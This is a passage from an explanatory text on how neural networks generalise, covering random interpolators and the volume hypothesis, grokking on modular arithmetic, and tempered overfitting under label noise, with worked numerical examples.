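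The argument above is slightly loose, because guess and check can take more than 1/p attempts. In *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024) proved a rigorous version with 3 ln(2/δ) in place of ln(1/δ), which raises the number of examples needed from 1,700 to about 2,500. They also showed that for most sufficiently large training sets, only a small share of interpolators generalise poorly, so a good result does not depend on drawing an unusually good one.

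Buzaglo and colleagues then found a lower limit for p. They assumed noiseless labels produced by a small "teacher" network, and a large "student" network with the same number of layers. Each weight takes one of Q values, including zero, with equal probability. This is partly realistic, because computers store numbers with finite precision. The student computes the same function as the teacher if a few of its units copy the teacher's weights and zero weights cut off the remaining units. The weights leading into the cut-off units can then take any value.

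For example, suppose a teacher with three hidden units labels the mangoes by colour and softness, and the student is the network with 1,000 hidden units and 4,001 weights and constants. The student matches the teacher if three of its units copy the teacher's nine incoming weights and constants, the output weights of those units and the output constant also match, and the other 997 output weights are zero. That fixes 1,010 numbers and leaves 2,991 free, so with Q = 256 the probability p is at least 256⁻¹⁰¹⁰. By the rigorous formula, a true error below 1% then takes about 560,000 mangoes.

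That is about a quarter of what the same reasoning would require for all 4,001 numbers, but it still doesn't help a shopper with 200 mangoes. The saving is much larger with many inputs. For example, if the inputs are the 784 pixels of an MNIST image and the teacher has ten hidden units, only 8,851 of the student's 786,001 numbers have to take particular values. Buzaglo and colleagues proved that redundancy among the weights can make a large network behave like a small one, but their guarantee is weakest for tasks with few features. The true p is probably much higher than their lower bound, because they counted only one way of hiding the teacher inside the student.

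Copying a teacher exactly is impossible when weights vary continuously, since the chance of drawing any exact value is zero. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, removed this restriction for ReLU networks of any depth. They drew weights uniformly from an interval and accepted a network if its outputs came within a small tolerance of every training label. If a network of width w and depth d can reproduce the target closely enough, the error of a random interpolator of width W and depth D is at most about

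w·d·W·D / n,

apart from logarithmic factors and a constant that depends on the number of inputs and outputs. For w = 5, d = 3, W = 100 and D = 10, the numerator is 15,000, while the large network has about 100,000 weights. The factor d is there because the weights now only have to be close to those of the small network, and small deviations can grow with each layer. Madhow and Wang derived similar rates for classification.

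They also allowed some wrong labels, which the interpolator has to fit. When a fixed share of the labels is wrong, their bound on the error is roughly that share times the width W, again ignoring logarithmic factors. With W = 100, the bound is informative only if fewer than about 1% of the labels are wrong.

All these guarantees depend on p, or on the size of the smallest network that reproduces the target, and for real data nobody knows either. Valle Pérez and colleagues avoided the problem by using the probability P(U) that a random network gets all the training labels right. The target is one of the functions that do so, so P(U) is at least p. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average error ε of random interpolators trained on m examples satisfies

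−ln(1 − ε) ≤ (ln(1/P(U)) + ln(2m/δ)) / (m − 1).

If a network labelled 10,000 images by coin flips, ln(1/P(U)) would be 6,931 and the bound would be about 50%, which is chance level for two classes. For a convolutional network trained on 10,000 MNIST images, with the digits 0–4 as one class and 5–9 as the other, the bound was 13.4%, so ln(1/P(U)) was about 1,400. The network's actual error was 2.3%. On CIFAR-10, also reduced to two classes, the bound was 48.5% and the error 32.0%. When Valle Pérez and colleagues replaced some labels with random ones, P(U) fell by many orders of magnitude, and the bound and the error both rose.

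The bound tracks the difficulty of each data set, but it is far too loose to predict near-perfect accuracy. It also applies to random interpolators, not to trained networks. Valle Pérez and colleagues assumed that training picks almost evenly among the weight settings that fit the data. They tested this on the network with seven inputs and found broadly similar probabilities for training and random sampling.

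### Does training matter?

If training picked almost evenly among the weight settings that fit the training data, a random interpolator should be about as accurate as a trained network. The underlying idea is the *volume hypothesis*, that among these settings, those that generalise well take up much more volume than those that do not. Chiang, Ni and colleagues tested this in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023), using guess and check and other gradient-free methods on small training sets. They found that the resulting networks had about the same test accuracy as those trained by stochastic gradient descent, and concluded that generalisation does not depend much on the choice of optimiser.

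Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced this agreement to how the starting weights were drawn. They took 16 MNIST images of the digits 0 and 7 and produced 2,000 small convolutional networks that classified all 16 correctly. When they drew each starting weight uniformly between −1 and 1, as Chiang and colleagues had done, training reached an average test accuracy of 83.6% and guess and check reached 82.8%. With a standard initialisation, which scales the weights to the size of each layer, training reached 96.3%. The accuracy of guess and check stayed about the same, because rescaling the weights does not change a ReLU network's classifications.

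The large starting weights made the network's outputs large, so once it classified every training image correctly, the loss was close to zero and the gradients were tiny. Training then stalled with the decision boundary still close to some images. Chiang and colleagues had in effect compared random interpolators with networks that had barely trained past their last error, so their comparison omits the margins that gradient descent gains after that point.

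Peleg and Hein also varied the size of the networks. Adding width improved the trained networks but hardly affected the random ones, so they attributed the benefit of width to gradient descent. Adding depth reduced the accuracy of both, which suggests that the architecture was responsible. They did not claim that depth is always harmful.

Training cut the error in this experiment from about 17% to under 4%. But the random networks reached 82.8% accuracy from 16 images without any gradients, well above the 50% expected from guessing, so the architecture also contributed.

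Guess and check takes too many attempts to show what happens with larger training sets. A classifier that guesses at random fits 16 two-class examples on average once in 65,536 attempts, and 32 examples once in 4.3 billion. Researchers therefore need a way to measure how common good interpolators are without finding one by random sampling.

### Counting interpolators without drawing them

In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) used the Wang–Landau algorithm, a method from statistical physics. Their basic network had 75,958 weights. Each weight in their networks was either −1 or 1, so the number of possible weight settings was finite, though enormous. Let g(A, Q) be the number of settings that classify A training images and Q test images correctly. If we knew g for every Q when A is the whole training set, we could calculate how test accuracy varies among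 random interpolators.

The algorithm estimates g with a random walk. At each step it flips a few weights, typically three to nine, and computes the new training and test accuracy. It accepts the change with probability g(old)/g(new), or always if this ratio is above 1. If the new pair of accuracies has a thousand times as many weight settings as the old one, the walk accepts the move once in a thousand tries on average. The walk therefore visits rare pairs as often as common ones, provided that the values of g are right.

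The true values are unknown at first, so the algorithm starts by setting its estimate for every pair of accuracies to 1. Each time the walk lands on a pair, the algorithm multiplies that pair's estimate by a factor, initially about 2.72, which makes another visit less likely. Once all pairs have had roughly the same number of visits, it replaces the factor with its square root and continues, so the corrections shrink until the estimates settle. Pakman and colleagues limited the walk to settings with at most five training errors and ran several walks in parallel, but a single case still took up to 645 hours.

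They compared the most common test accuracy among interpolators with the accuracy of networks trained by a gradient method, a version of Adam adapted to binary weights. These are the results for the basic network on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images. Both have ten classes, so chance level is 10%.

| Data set | Training images | Random interpolators | Trained on the full set at each step | Trained on small batches |
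|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 69.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 75.7% |

On MNIST, the lead of full-set training shrank from 30.2 points with 30 images to 13.5 points with 600. Pakman and colleagues found the same general trend in a wider and a deeper network, with some exceptions. Interpolators also became more alike as the training set grew, so their test accuracies clustered more tightly around the most common value.

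However, the trend is less clear in the ratio of errors, which is arguably the better measure for near-perfect accuracy. On MNIST, random interpolators made about 1.7 times as many errors as networks trained on the full set with 30 images, and 2.2 times as many with 600. On Fashion-MNIST the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. These ratios do not clearly show that training stops mattering, and none of the random interpolators came close to near-perfect accuracy.

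Other experiments favour random interpolators. In *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (2025), Yang, Zhang and colleagues applied a related method to networks with up to a million continuous weights. They treated each weight as a particle in a physical system and measured entropy, the logarithm of the volume of weight space with a given training loss and test result. At low training loss, the highest-entropy states, which are the typical ones, generally did better than networks trained by stochastic gradient descent. The journal version, *High entropy advantage in neural networks generalizability* (2026), adds that the advantage was larger in narrower networks.

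Pakman and colleagues attribute the conflict with Peleg and Hein mainly to the amount of training data, which was much larger in Yang and colleagues' experiments. This is plausible, and their own results for intermediate sizes support it. But the studies also differ in their weights, networks and tasks, and Peleg and Hein's results show that the outcome depends heavily on the quality of the training used for comparison.

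The closest match to a small, low-dimensional task is *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (Zhang, 2022). It used a small fully connected network and a spiral data set, whose classes form interleaved arms in a plane. The typical network with zero training error had very high test accuracy, which increased with depth. On such a task, the architecture and the data may be enough for excellent test accuracy without help from gradient descent.

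Typical interpolators may also be more robust to later training. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compares them with trained networks on modular arithmetic. Both kinds of network generalised well at first. After they had also memorised new, noisy examples, the typical networks kept a test accuracy of about 95% on the original task, while those trained with AdamW, which includes weight decay, fell to about 75%.

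### Width and depth pull in opposite directions

Experiments can't show whether gradient descent is ever necessary for generalisation, because a different architecture or a better sampling method might change the result. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) gave a proof for matrix factorisation, in which a network with several layers has to recover a low-rank matrix from partial information. Arora and colleagues had already studied gradient descent on the same kind of problem.

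If a table with the rows (1, 2) and (3, ?) has rank 1, the second row is a multiple of the first and the missing entry is 6. Any number is consistent with the three known entries, so a learner finds 6 only if it is biased towards tables of low rank.

In a wide two-layer network, each entry of the table is the sum of many products of random weights. As the width grows, the entries behave more and more like independent normal draws, so in the limit, fitting the three known entries gives no information about the fourth. Alexander and colleagues proved that guess and check becomes no better than a random draw that ignores the training data. Their result covers linear networks and those with symmetric units such as tanh, but not ReLU networks. Earlier work had proved that gradient descent from small starting weights generalises well in the two-layer linear case when there are enough suitable measurements,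 so gradient descent is provably better in that case.

Depth has the opposite effect. The product of many random matrices is usually close to rank 1, so a deep random network that fits the known entries is likely to put a number close to 6 in the gap. For linear networks and a table of rank 1, Alexander and colleagues proved that the probability of a poor result shrinks in proportion to 1/d for depth d. Depth helps here because the target also has rank 1. In experiments with 5 × 5 tables of rank 1 and 15 measurements, guess and check got worse with width and better with depth, while gradient descent generalised well throughout in the linear and tanh networks.

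Alexander and colleagues acknowledge a gap in the theorem on width. The theorem fixes how closely a network must fit the training data and then increases the width, so guess and check might still generalise at any given width if a closer fit were required. The theorem is also consistent with the guarantees for networks that contain a small teacher, because those guarantees require more examples as the student gets wider and no longer apply if the width grows while the training set stays the same size.

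For small tasks, the evidence on balance suggests that random interpolators generalise much better than chance, and that careful training usually improves generalisation considerably further when examples are few. The volume hypothesis is more convincing when there is plenty of data for the difficulty of the task, which can mean a modest number of examples if there are few features.

### Is simplicity an explanation?

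The experiments on random weights encourage the popular explanation that networks generalise because they are biased towards simple functions. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that the classical theorem connects generalisation with the simplicity, or low capacity, of a whole class of models, whereas the newer accounts refer to the simplicity of the individual model that training finds. They know of no comparable theorem for individual models, and they argue that the familiar word "simplicity" makes a substantial assumption look like an established principle.

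The simplicity of a single function depends on the language used to describe it. An intricate rule about mangoes becomes short in a language that has a one-letter name for it. Counting parameters does not solve the problem, because the curves sin(αx) have only one adjustable parameter, α, yet their VC dimension is infinite.

One reply is that the network itself provides the description language. If random weights produce a function f with probability P(f), we can define its complexity as −log₂ P(f) bits, without having to choose an encoding. For the single unit in the mango example, "every mango is good" then has a complexity of 1.9 bits, and "only mangoes that are both soft and brown are good" has a complexity of 6.1 bits. The counting argument proves that the number of examples needed grows in proportion to the target's complexity, defined this way.

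This removes the arbitrariness, but the theorem still relies on an assumption about the target. It guarantees low error if the target is probable under random weights, but it does not explain why the rules of real mango markets should be. Even a short rule, such as parity, can be hard for networks. Pakman and colleagues make a related criticism of the volume hypothesis. Whether an interpolator generalises well depends on data outside the training set, so they regard the large volume of good solutions as a consequence of simplicity bias, not a separate explanation.

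A stronger reply uses bounds such as the one based on P(U), which apply to every source of data and don't assume that the target is simple. The bound is tight if random networks produce the training labels unusually often, and vacuous if the labels are random. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that such bounds are tight only when the functions that fit the data happen to suit the prior, which is again an assumption about the problem. That is correct, but in this case one can check the assumption on the training data. Classical theory still differs in that a low-capacity class has a useful guarantee before anyone has seen the data.

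Mingard and colleagues kept the data the same and varied the strength of the network's preference for simple functions. Accuracy changed when the target was simple but not when it was complex. This is evidence that a match between network and target causes good generalisation, which is a more modest claim than the popular summary of their work. The experiments don't show that targets in general are simple.

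Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss three ways to justify that last step. The first is to assume that the world is simple, which they find too sweeping to explain much. The second is that the people who collect data choose what to measure and how to classify it, and these choices may produce simple patterns that a learner can find. The third is to look for a reason specific to one domain. For example, they cite an argument that photographs have characteristic statistical regularities that deep networks are well suited to exploit.

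The domain-by-domain approach fits the evidence best, though they describe it as something of a retreat because it replaces a general principle with separate investigations. Teney and colleagues found that ReLU networks suit images better than many tabular data sets, and a preference for rank 1 helps only when the target has rank 1. Someone with a single small data set only needs to know whether a network generalises on that data, and fresh test examples show this more directly than any measure of simplicity.

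## Perfect accuracy that arrives late: arithmetic tasks

On small arithmetic tasks, a network can classify every training example correctly while its accuracy on new ones is still at chance, then reach almost 100% test accuracy after a thousand times as many steps as it took to fit the training data. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) reported this delayed jump in *Grokking* and named it *grokking*. Their best-known example used no weight decay.

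### A table that defeats similarity

In addition modulo 97, numbers return to 0 after 96, like hours on a clock, so 60 + 50 gives 13. The full table has 97 × 97 = 9,409 cells, each with one of 97 possible answers. Researchers train a network on some of the cells and test it on the rest. No label is wrong and no classes overlap, so the Bayes error is zero.

The inputs do not encode how large the numbers are. Each number is a separate symbol, usually coded as 97 inputs of which one is 1 and the rest are 0, so 60 is no closer to 61 than to 5. Two different cells are therefore most alike when they share a row or column. But cells in the same row or column never have the same answer, because changing one number always changes the sum. The nearest-neighbour rule therefore gets an unseen cell wrong whenever there is a training cell in its row or column. The rule scores 0%, while guessing scores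 about 1%.

A network can generalise to unseen sums modulo 97 if it represents each number as an angle, with 97 as a full turn, and adds the angles. For example, 60 is 0.619 of a turn and 50 is 0.515. Their sum, 1.134 turns, points in the same direction as 13, which is the correct answer. Power and colleagues found a similar circular arrangement in the output weights of a network trained on modular addition.

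The best-known run in "Grokking: Generalization Beyond Overfitting on Small Algorithmic Datasets" trained a small transformer, the design behind most language models, on division modulo 97, where x/y is the number that gives x when multiplied by y. The network had about 400,000 weights, or 86 per training example, and was trained with Adam on half of the table of x/y values. Training accuracy was nearly perfect within 1,000 steps, but test accuracy hardly moved before step 100,000 and approached 100% only near step 1,000,000. The test loss rose from about step 100 to step 100,000 before it began to fall again, so early stopping would have kept a network with test accuracy near chance.

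On some tables, such as the one for x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the transformer memorised its training cells but did not generalise within the allotted steps, even when trained on 95% of the table.

### Weight norm or learned features?

*Omnigrok* attributed the delay to the weight norm, the overall size of the weights. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) trained networks at many fixed norms. Training loss was close to zero at every norm above a certain value, but test loss was low only in a narrow range of norms. A network that starts above this range quickly fits the training data while its weights are still close to their initial values, and generalises only after something shrinks them.

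Weight decay of strength γ shrinks the norm in proportion to e^(−γt), so reaching a norm w_c at which the network generalises from a starting norm w₀ takes time ln(w₀/w_c)/γ. Halving the norm takes 0.7 units of time when γ = 1 and 23 when γ = 0.03, and it never happens when γ = 0. On a small task with doubled starting weights, the time to generalise was inversely proportional to γ, as predicted, and the network did not generalise without weight decay. With halved starting weights, it generalised quickly with or without weight decay.

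The norm cannot be the whole explanation. Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023) noted in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* that rescaling the weights of a homogeneous network does not change its classifications, so every classifier available at one norm is available at all others. They proved that a network with large starting weights, α times the usual size, and small weight decay λ first behaves like a classifier in the lazy regime, with nearly fixed features, then moves abruptly towards a large-margin solution at a time of about ln(α)/λ. They also constructed a task on which the lazy solution had perfect test accuracy and longer training ruined it.

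Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues showed in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023) that the same change from nearly fixed to learned features can occur without weight decay. They trained a network with one hidden layer on 90% of the addition table modulo 23, using plain gradient descent and squared loss. Test accuracy rose late, while the weight norm was increasing, which contradicts the norm explanation. The test set had only 53 cells, but they saw the same pattern with other moduli.

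A second experiment distinguishes the two explanations more clearly. Multiplying a network's output by a large constant makes it lazy, just as large starting weights do, but leaves the weight norm unchanged. Kumar and colleagues lengthened or removed the delay by changing only this constant, in a transformer learning modular addition and on the MNIST task from *Omnigrok*. Large starting weights therefore seem to cause the delay by making the network lazy.

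The delay also depends on how well the starting features suit the task. Lazy training reduces some error patterns faster than others, and Kumar and colleagues trained networks on random inputs with one of these patterns as the target. With the pattern that the starting network learns fastest, training and test loss fell together. With the 70th fastest, test loss fell late, and with the 100th the network never generalised from the available data. Grokking thus needs starting features that suit the task poorly, but enough data for learned features to succeed.

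This helps explain why ordinary data seldom show a long delay before test accuracy rises. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark note that good features raise test accuracy from about 95% to 100% on MNIST, but from chance to 100% in arithmetic. To produce a clear delay on MNIST, they had to cut the training set to 1,000 images and enlarge the initial weights. *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena* (2025) treats grokking as the result of a poor initialisation, which smaller initial weights, a smaller output scale or larger targets can correct.

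### Rounding errors in runs without weight decay

The change from fixed to learned features did not explain why many networks trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, never generalised without weight decay. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) reported this for small transformers on modular addition, whereas Kumar and colleagues had used squared loss in their run without weight decay.

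Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, traced the failure to computer arithmetic. The cross-entropy loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the amount by which the output for the correct class exceeds the combined outputs for the others. Standard 32-bit numbers hold about seven significant digits, so once m exceeds about 16, the computer rounds 1 + e^(−m) to exactly 1. The loss and the gradient for the correct class then become exactly zero. Training pushes an interpolating network towards this point because the network can always lower its loss by scaling up its weights.

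"Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability" tested addition modulo 113 on a network with two hidden layers of 200 units and no weight decay. When the network was trained on 40% of the addition table, test accuracy stayed at chance. With more of the table, accuracy began to rise but stopped when rounding errors set in, which happened later if the loss was computed with 64-bit numbers. Replacing the exponential in the loss with a function that grows more slowly, a change called StableMax, let the network generalise from 40% of the table, and its weight norm rose substantially as it did.

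Prieto and colleagues also changed the optimiser, removing the part of each step that only rescales the weights. Networks then generalised without the long delay, and one version reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps. This suggests weight decay had helped by cancelling useless growth in the weights. The results also limit the explanation based on learned features, because with cross-entropy, or with more than one hidden layer, changing the output scale changed how long networks took to fit the training data but never made an unregularised network generalise.

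Rounding can also have the opposite effect. In *Grokking or Glitching?*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied the sudden jumps in training loss that often occur in long runs with Adam, which earlier work had attributed to the optimiser itself. When the computer rounds the correct class's gradient to zero, that gradient no longer cancels the tiny gradients for the wrong classes. The last layer's weights and its inputs then drift in opposite directions, each enlarging the other, until m falls below the threshold for some examples and their gradients return. Adam divides each step by the recent size of the gradients, which is now very small, so the next step is about 40 times larger than usual and the loss jumps. Computing only the loss in 64-bit numbers removed these jumps.

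On division modulo 97, test accuracy rose with each spike and reached 100% after 500,000 steps. Power and colleagues had used the same operation and optimiser, also without weight decay, so rounding errors may have helped their network generalise too.

Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, rewrote the loss so that it never adds e^(−m) to 1 directly. They trained networks without weight decay on the rule a² + b² modulo 97. Test accuracy was similar with the standard and corrected losses up to 61%. A spike then cut it to 23% with the standard loss, while it reached 85% with the corrected loss. They argue that spikes help only in some designs, where each spike enlarges the weights and so acts as an accidental reduction in step size.

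These are the main results without weight decay:

| Task and share of table used for training | Loss and optimiser | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Division mod 97, 50% (Power and colleagues) | Cross-entropy, Adam | Near 100% after about 1,000,000 steps |
| Division mod 97 (Liu, Cao and colleagues) | Cross-entropy, Adam | 100% after 500,000 steps, rising at each spike |
| Addition mod 23, 90% (Kumar and colleagues) | Squared loss, gradient descent | Late rise |
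| Addition mod 97, 40% (Lyu and colleagues) | Cross-entropy, gradient descent | Perfect eventually, but no sharp jump |
| Addition mod 113, 40% (Prieto and colleagues) | Cross-entropy, AdamW with no decay | Chance |
| Addition mod 113, 40% (Prieto and colleagues) | StableMax, AdamW with no decay | Late rise |
| a² + b² mod 97 (Barron and colleagues) | Standard cross-entropy, Adam | 61%, then 23% |
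| a² + b² mod 97 (Barron and colleagues) | Corrected cross-entropy, Adam | 85% |

Lyu and colleagues estimate, as cited by Liu, Cao and colleagues, that grokking with cross-entropy and plain gradient descent would take about 10^100 steps without weight decay. The loss falls roughly like 1/t, so ten times as many steps add only about 2.3 to m. Adam avoids most of this slowdown because it enlarges its steps as the gradients shrink.

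### Slow relaxation or escape over a barrier?

In *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025) studied the delay in a one-layer transformer trained on half of the 4,489 cells of arithmetic tables modulo 67. They used a version of the Wang–Landau method to estimate how much of weight space corresponds to each combination of training loss and test accuracy. At low training loss, they found no dip in this volume between poor and good test accuracy, as there would be if the network had to cross a barrier to generalise.

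They compare memorising to cooling a liquid so fast that it becomes a glass, whose molecules are stuck in a disordered arrangement and settle only slowly into a more stable one. Similarly, ordinary training quickly reaches a low loss in an untypical region of weight space where networks generalise badly, then drifts towards the much larger region where they generalise well. This fits the volume hypothesis, but here networks from ordinary training at first generalise worse than typical networks with the same loss, the reverse of what Peleg and Hein found with 16 MNIST images.

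The team also built an optimiser from the sampling method. It found generalising networks about as quickly as AdamW, with almost no delay and no limit on the weights. Many of these networks had large weight norms, which is further evidence against the explanation in *Omnigrok*. The estimated volumes depend on the bounds the team placed on the weights, but they chose these bounds to cover the range that normal training reaches.

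*Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) argues the opposite, that barriers trap the network until the noise of small batches carries it across. In its theory, the logarithm of the escape time is proportional to the batch size divided by the learning rate. Doubling the batch size would therefore lengthen a wait of a thousand steps to roughly a million. The theory uses a minimal model with a penalty on squared weights, so it does not directly cover unregularised runs. Batch noise also cannot be necessary in general, because Lyu and colleagues observed grokking with full-batch gradient descent.

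The learned-features and slow-relaxation accounts are compatible, since both describe a quick but poor fit followed by slow improvement. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) derives the same two phases mathematically, with weight decay driving the slow one. Less is settled about what sets the pace without weight decay, and *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) still describes the causal role of the weight norm as unclear.

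### Close to the critical training fraction

Training and test accuracy rise together when a network trains on enough of the table, but test accuracy never rises if the training share is too small. Power and colleagues studied the range in between, using weight decay and a table whose 14,400 cells give the results of combining two reorderings of five objects. For each training fraction, they recorded the median number of steps to 99% test accuracy over seven random seeds. When the network trained on 25–30% of the table, each one-point cut in that share raised the median by 40–50%. At that rate, a five-point cut would multiply it by five to eight. The time needed to fit the training cells stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps.

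A fixed limit on training time makes this steep curve look like a threshold. Suppose the limit is 1.5 times the median time at 28% of the table. At 27%, which is 144 fewer cells, the same limit is only about equal to the median, so roughly half the runs will fail even though they differ only in their seeds. Near the critical fraction, a single success or failure is therefore weak evidence about the next run, and a failed run may have stopped too soon.

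The critical fraction also depends on the training method. In tests limited to 100,000 steps, Power and colleagues needed less than half as much data with weight decay as with most other changes they tried. The learning rate had to be within a roughly tenfold range. The coding of the inputs also matters. When Prieto and colleagues replaced the 113 inputs for each number with a random code of 14 binary digits, memorising became harder, and training and test accuracy rose together without regularisation.

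Some differences between seeds come from rounding. Barron and colleagues trained small transformers with weight decay on half of the addition table modulo 31. With the standard loss computed in 32-bit precision, average test accuracy was 94.3%, with a spread of 5.4 points between seeds. With the corrected loss, it was 100.0%, with no measurable spread.

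## What label noise does in low dimensions

Arithmetic tables contain no wrong labels, but when a training set does, an interpolating network has to learn the mistakes along with the rule. If the inputs have only a few features, those mistakes usually reduce accuracy on new data, and collecting more examples does not eliminate the added error.

### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, classified learning methods by what happens to their error as the training set grows without limit while the source of the data stays the same. For a method that keeps fitting every noisy label, there are three possible outcomes:

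- *Benign* overfitting: the error falls to the Bayes error.
- *Tempered* overfitting: the error levels off above the Bayes error but below chance level.
- *Catastrophic* overfitting: the error approaches chance level, which is 50% for two equally common classes. If the task is to predict a quantity, the error grows without limit.

In experiments, interpolating networks usually showed tempered overfitting. A large image network was trained on a two-class version of CIFAR-10, animals against vehicles, with a share of the training labels flipped. Its test error settled at a level that rose with the share of flipped labels, and adding images did not bring it down to the Bayes error. The same happened with a three-layer network on points in ten dimensions, even though every point had the same true label.

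*What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) restates the three outcomes in terms of information. If 10% of 200 labels are wrong at random, any interpolator has to store about 94 bits of noise. In a benign interpolator, the stored noise has no effect on predictions for fresh inputs. In a tempered one, a fixed fraction of it affects those predictions.

### Copying the nearest mango

Suppose the shopper mislabels a random 10% of the training mangoes, and these mangoes are so dense that the nearest one to any new mango almost always has the same true quality. The nearest-neighbour rule copies that mango's label, which is wrong 10% of the time. Its *clean error*, the error measured against the true rule, is therefore about 10%, although a perfect classifier exists.

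If the test labels are flipped at the same rate, the prediction disagrees with the test label whenever exactly one of them is wrong. This happens with probability 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%, while the best possible error on these noisy labels is 10%. In general, a flip rate of p gives an error of p against the true labels and 2p(1 − p) against the noisy ones. In this pattern, called tempered overfitting, adding training mangoes does not reduce the error, because each mango determines the prediction over a smaller region but the mislabelled ones still cover 10% of the total.

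Class overlap has the same effect as labelling errors. In the market where one mango in twenty is rotten inside, the nearest-neighbour rule has an error of 9.5%, while the lowest possible error is 5%.

Taking the majority label of the three nearest mangoes lowers the clean error to 2.8%, because the majority is wrong only when at least two of the three labels are wrong. With five neighbours the error is 0.9%. These rules no longer interpolate, because correctly labelled neighbours can outvote a mislabelled training mango. Mallinar and colleagues classify majority voting as benign if the number of neighbours grows slowly with the training set.

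### A flipped label in the plane and in many dimensions

Some methods average over neighbours and still fit every label. One divides the plane into triangles whose corners are training points, labelled +1 or −1, and interpolates linearly between the labels within each triangle. The sign of the interpolated value gives the predicted class.

If one corner of a triangle has a flipped label, the sheet has the wrong sign only where that corner has more than half the weight in the average. That region is a copy of the triangle with sides half as long, so it covers a quarter of the area. On a line, the triangles become segments, and half of each segment with one flipped end has the wrong sign. With d features, the fraction is 1/2ᵈ of the corresponding shape, so the harm from a single flipped corner quickly becomes negligible as d grows.

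Several corners can be wrong at once. With 10% flips in the plane, 24.3% of triangles have one wrong corner, 2.7% have two and 0.1% have three. The sheet is wrong over a quarter, three quarters and all of these triangles respectively, which gives a clean error of 8.2%. The same calculation for other numbers of features, always with dense data, gives:

| Features | Nearest neighbour | Flat sheets through the labels |
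|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 10% | 8.2% |
| 5 | 10% | 3.8% |
| 10 | 10% | 1.0% |
| 20 | 10% | 0.09% |

High dimension helps only methods that average, so it does not help the nearest-neighbour rule. The last rows of the table are also hypothetical, because nobody has dense data in 20 dimensions.

Mallinar and colleagues found a slower improvement with dimension for very wide ReLU networks in the lazy regime. They used an approximation from statistical physics to calculate the squared error that remains with unlimited data. For d-dimensional data, the part caused by fitting noise is about 1/d of the noise variance, or about half in two dimensions and a tenth in ten.

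### Theorems for two-layer ReLU networks

Kornowski, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that the kind of overfitting can depend on the number of features. They chose a simple task in which the true label is always +1 and each training label is −1 with probability p. A two-layer network is trained with the logistic or exponential loss and fits all the labels. The direction of its weights then approaches a stationary point of the margin-maximisation problem, as Lyu and Li had shown.

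They proved that, with one feature spread evenly between 0 and 1, overfitting is tempered for networks of any width that can fit the data. If training reaches a local optimum of the margin problem, the clean error is proportional to p. Wherever a −1 example lies between two +1 examples, the network's output runs in a straight line from −1 at that example to +1 at each neighbour, so it has the wrong sign for half of each gap, as in the first row of the table.

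If training reaches only a stationary point, the guarantee is much weaker. The clean error is then guaranteed only to lie between a multiple of p⁵ and a multiple of √p. For p = 0.1, p⁵ is 0.00001 and √p is about 0.32.

The theorem for many features assumes inputs spread evenly over a sphere, a flip rate below some constant, and a network whose margin is close to the maximum. If the number of features exceeds roughly the square of the number of examples, the clean error is close to zero and falls exponentially as features are added. For 200 mangoes, the threshold is about 40,000 features, ignoring constants and logarithms.

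Two random directions in the plane typically have a cosine of about 0.7 in absolute value, but in 40,000 dimensions the typical value is about 0.005. In 40,000 dimensions, a unit that points towards one mislabelled example therefore hardly responds to any other input. The units' bias terms make the network output +1 by default. Without them, a network with two hidden units that fits even one −1 label misclassifies at least half of all inputs.

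A companion theorem requires only a stationary point, but the number of features must exceed roughly the fourth power of the number of examples times the fourth power of the width. With 200 examples and a width of ten units, that is about 16 trillion features, so the theorem has little bearing on real networks.

Kornowski and colleagues filled part of the gap with experiments on networks of 1,000 hidden units, trained on 500 or 2,000 examples. As the number of features grew relative to the number of examples, the clean error fell gradually from roughly proportional to p to almost zero. With flip rates near 50%, it stayed well above zero even in the highest dimension. Changing the width from 50 to 3,000 units made little difference. They left open the theory for a fixed number of features above one, the usual situation for a small tabular dataset.

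In *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets*, Harel, Hoza and colleagues (2024) proved results for deep networks that don't require the input to have only one feature or an enormous number of them. When labels are flipped independently with probability p, both the smallest interpolating network and a random interpolating network have a noisy error close to 2p(1 − p), the same as the nearest-neighbour rule. The proof covers networks with binary weights, at least 16 layers and binary inputs.

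Having many features does not guarantee benign overfitting. *Training shallow ReLU networks on noisy data using hinge loss* (George, Murray and colleagues, 2023) studies inputs that combine one direction shared by each class with a private random direction for every example. The hinge loss is exactly zero once an example has a sufficient margin, so training can stop completely. If the shared direction is strong, the network learns the rule and never fits the wrong labels. If it is too weak, the network fits everything and generalises poorly. At intermediate strengths, overfitting is benign.

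### Predicting a quantity: the measure of error matters

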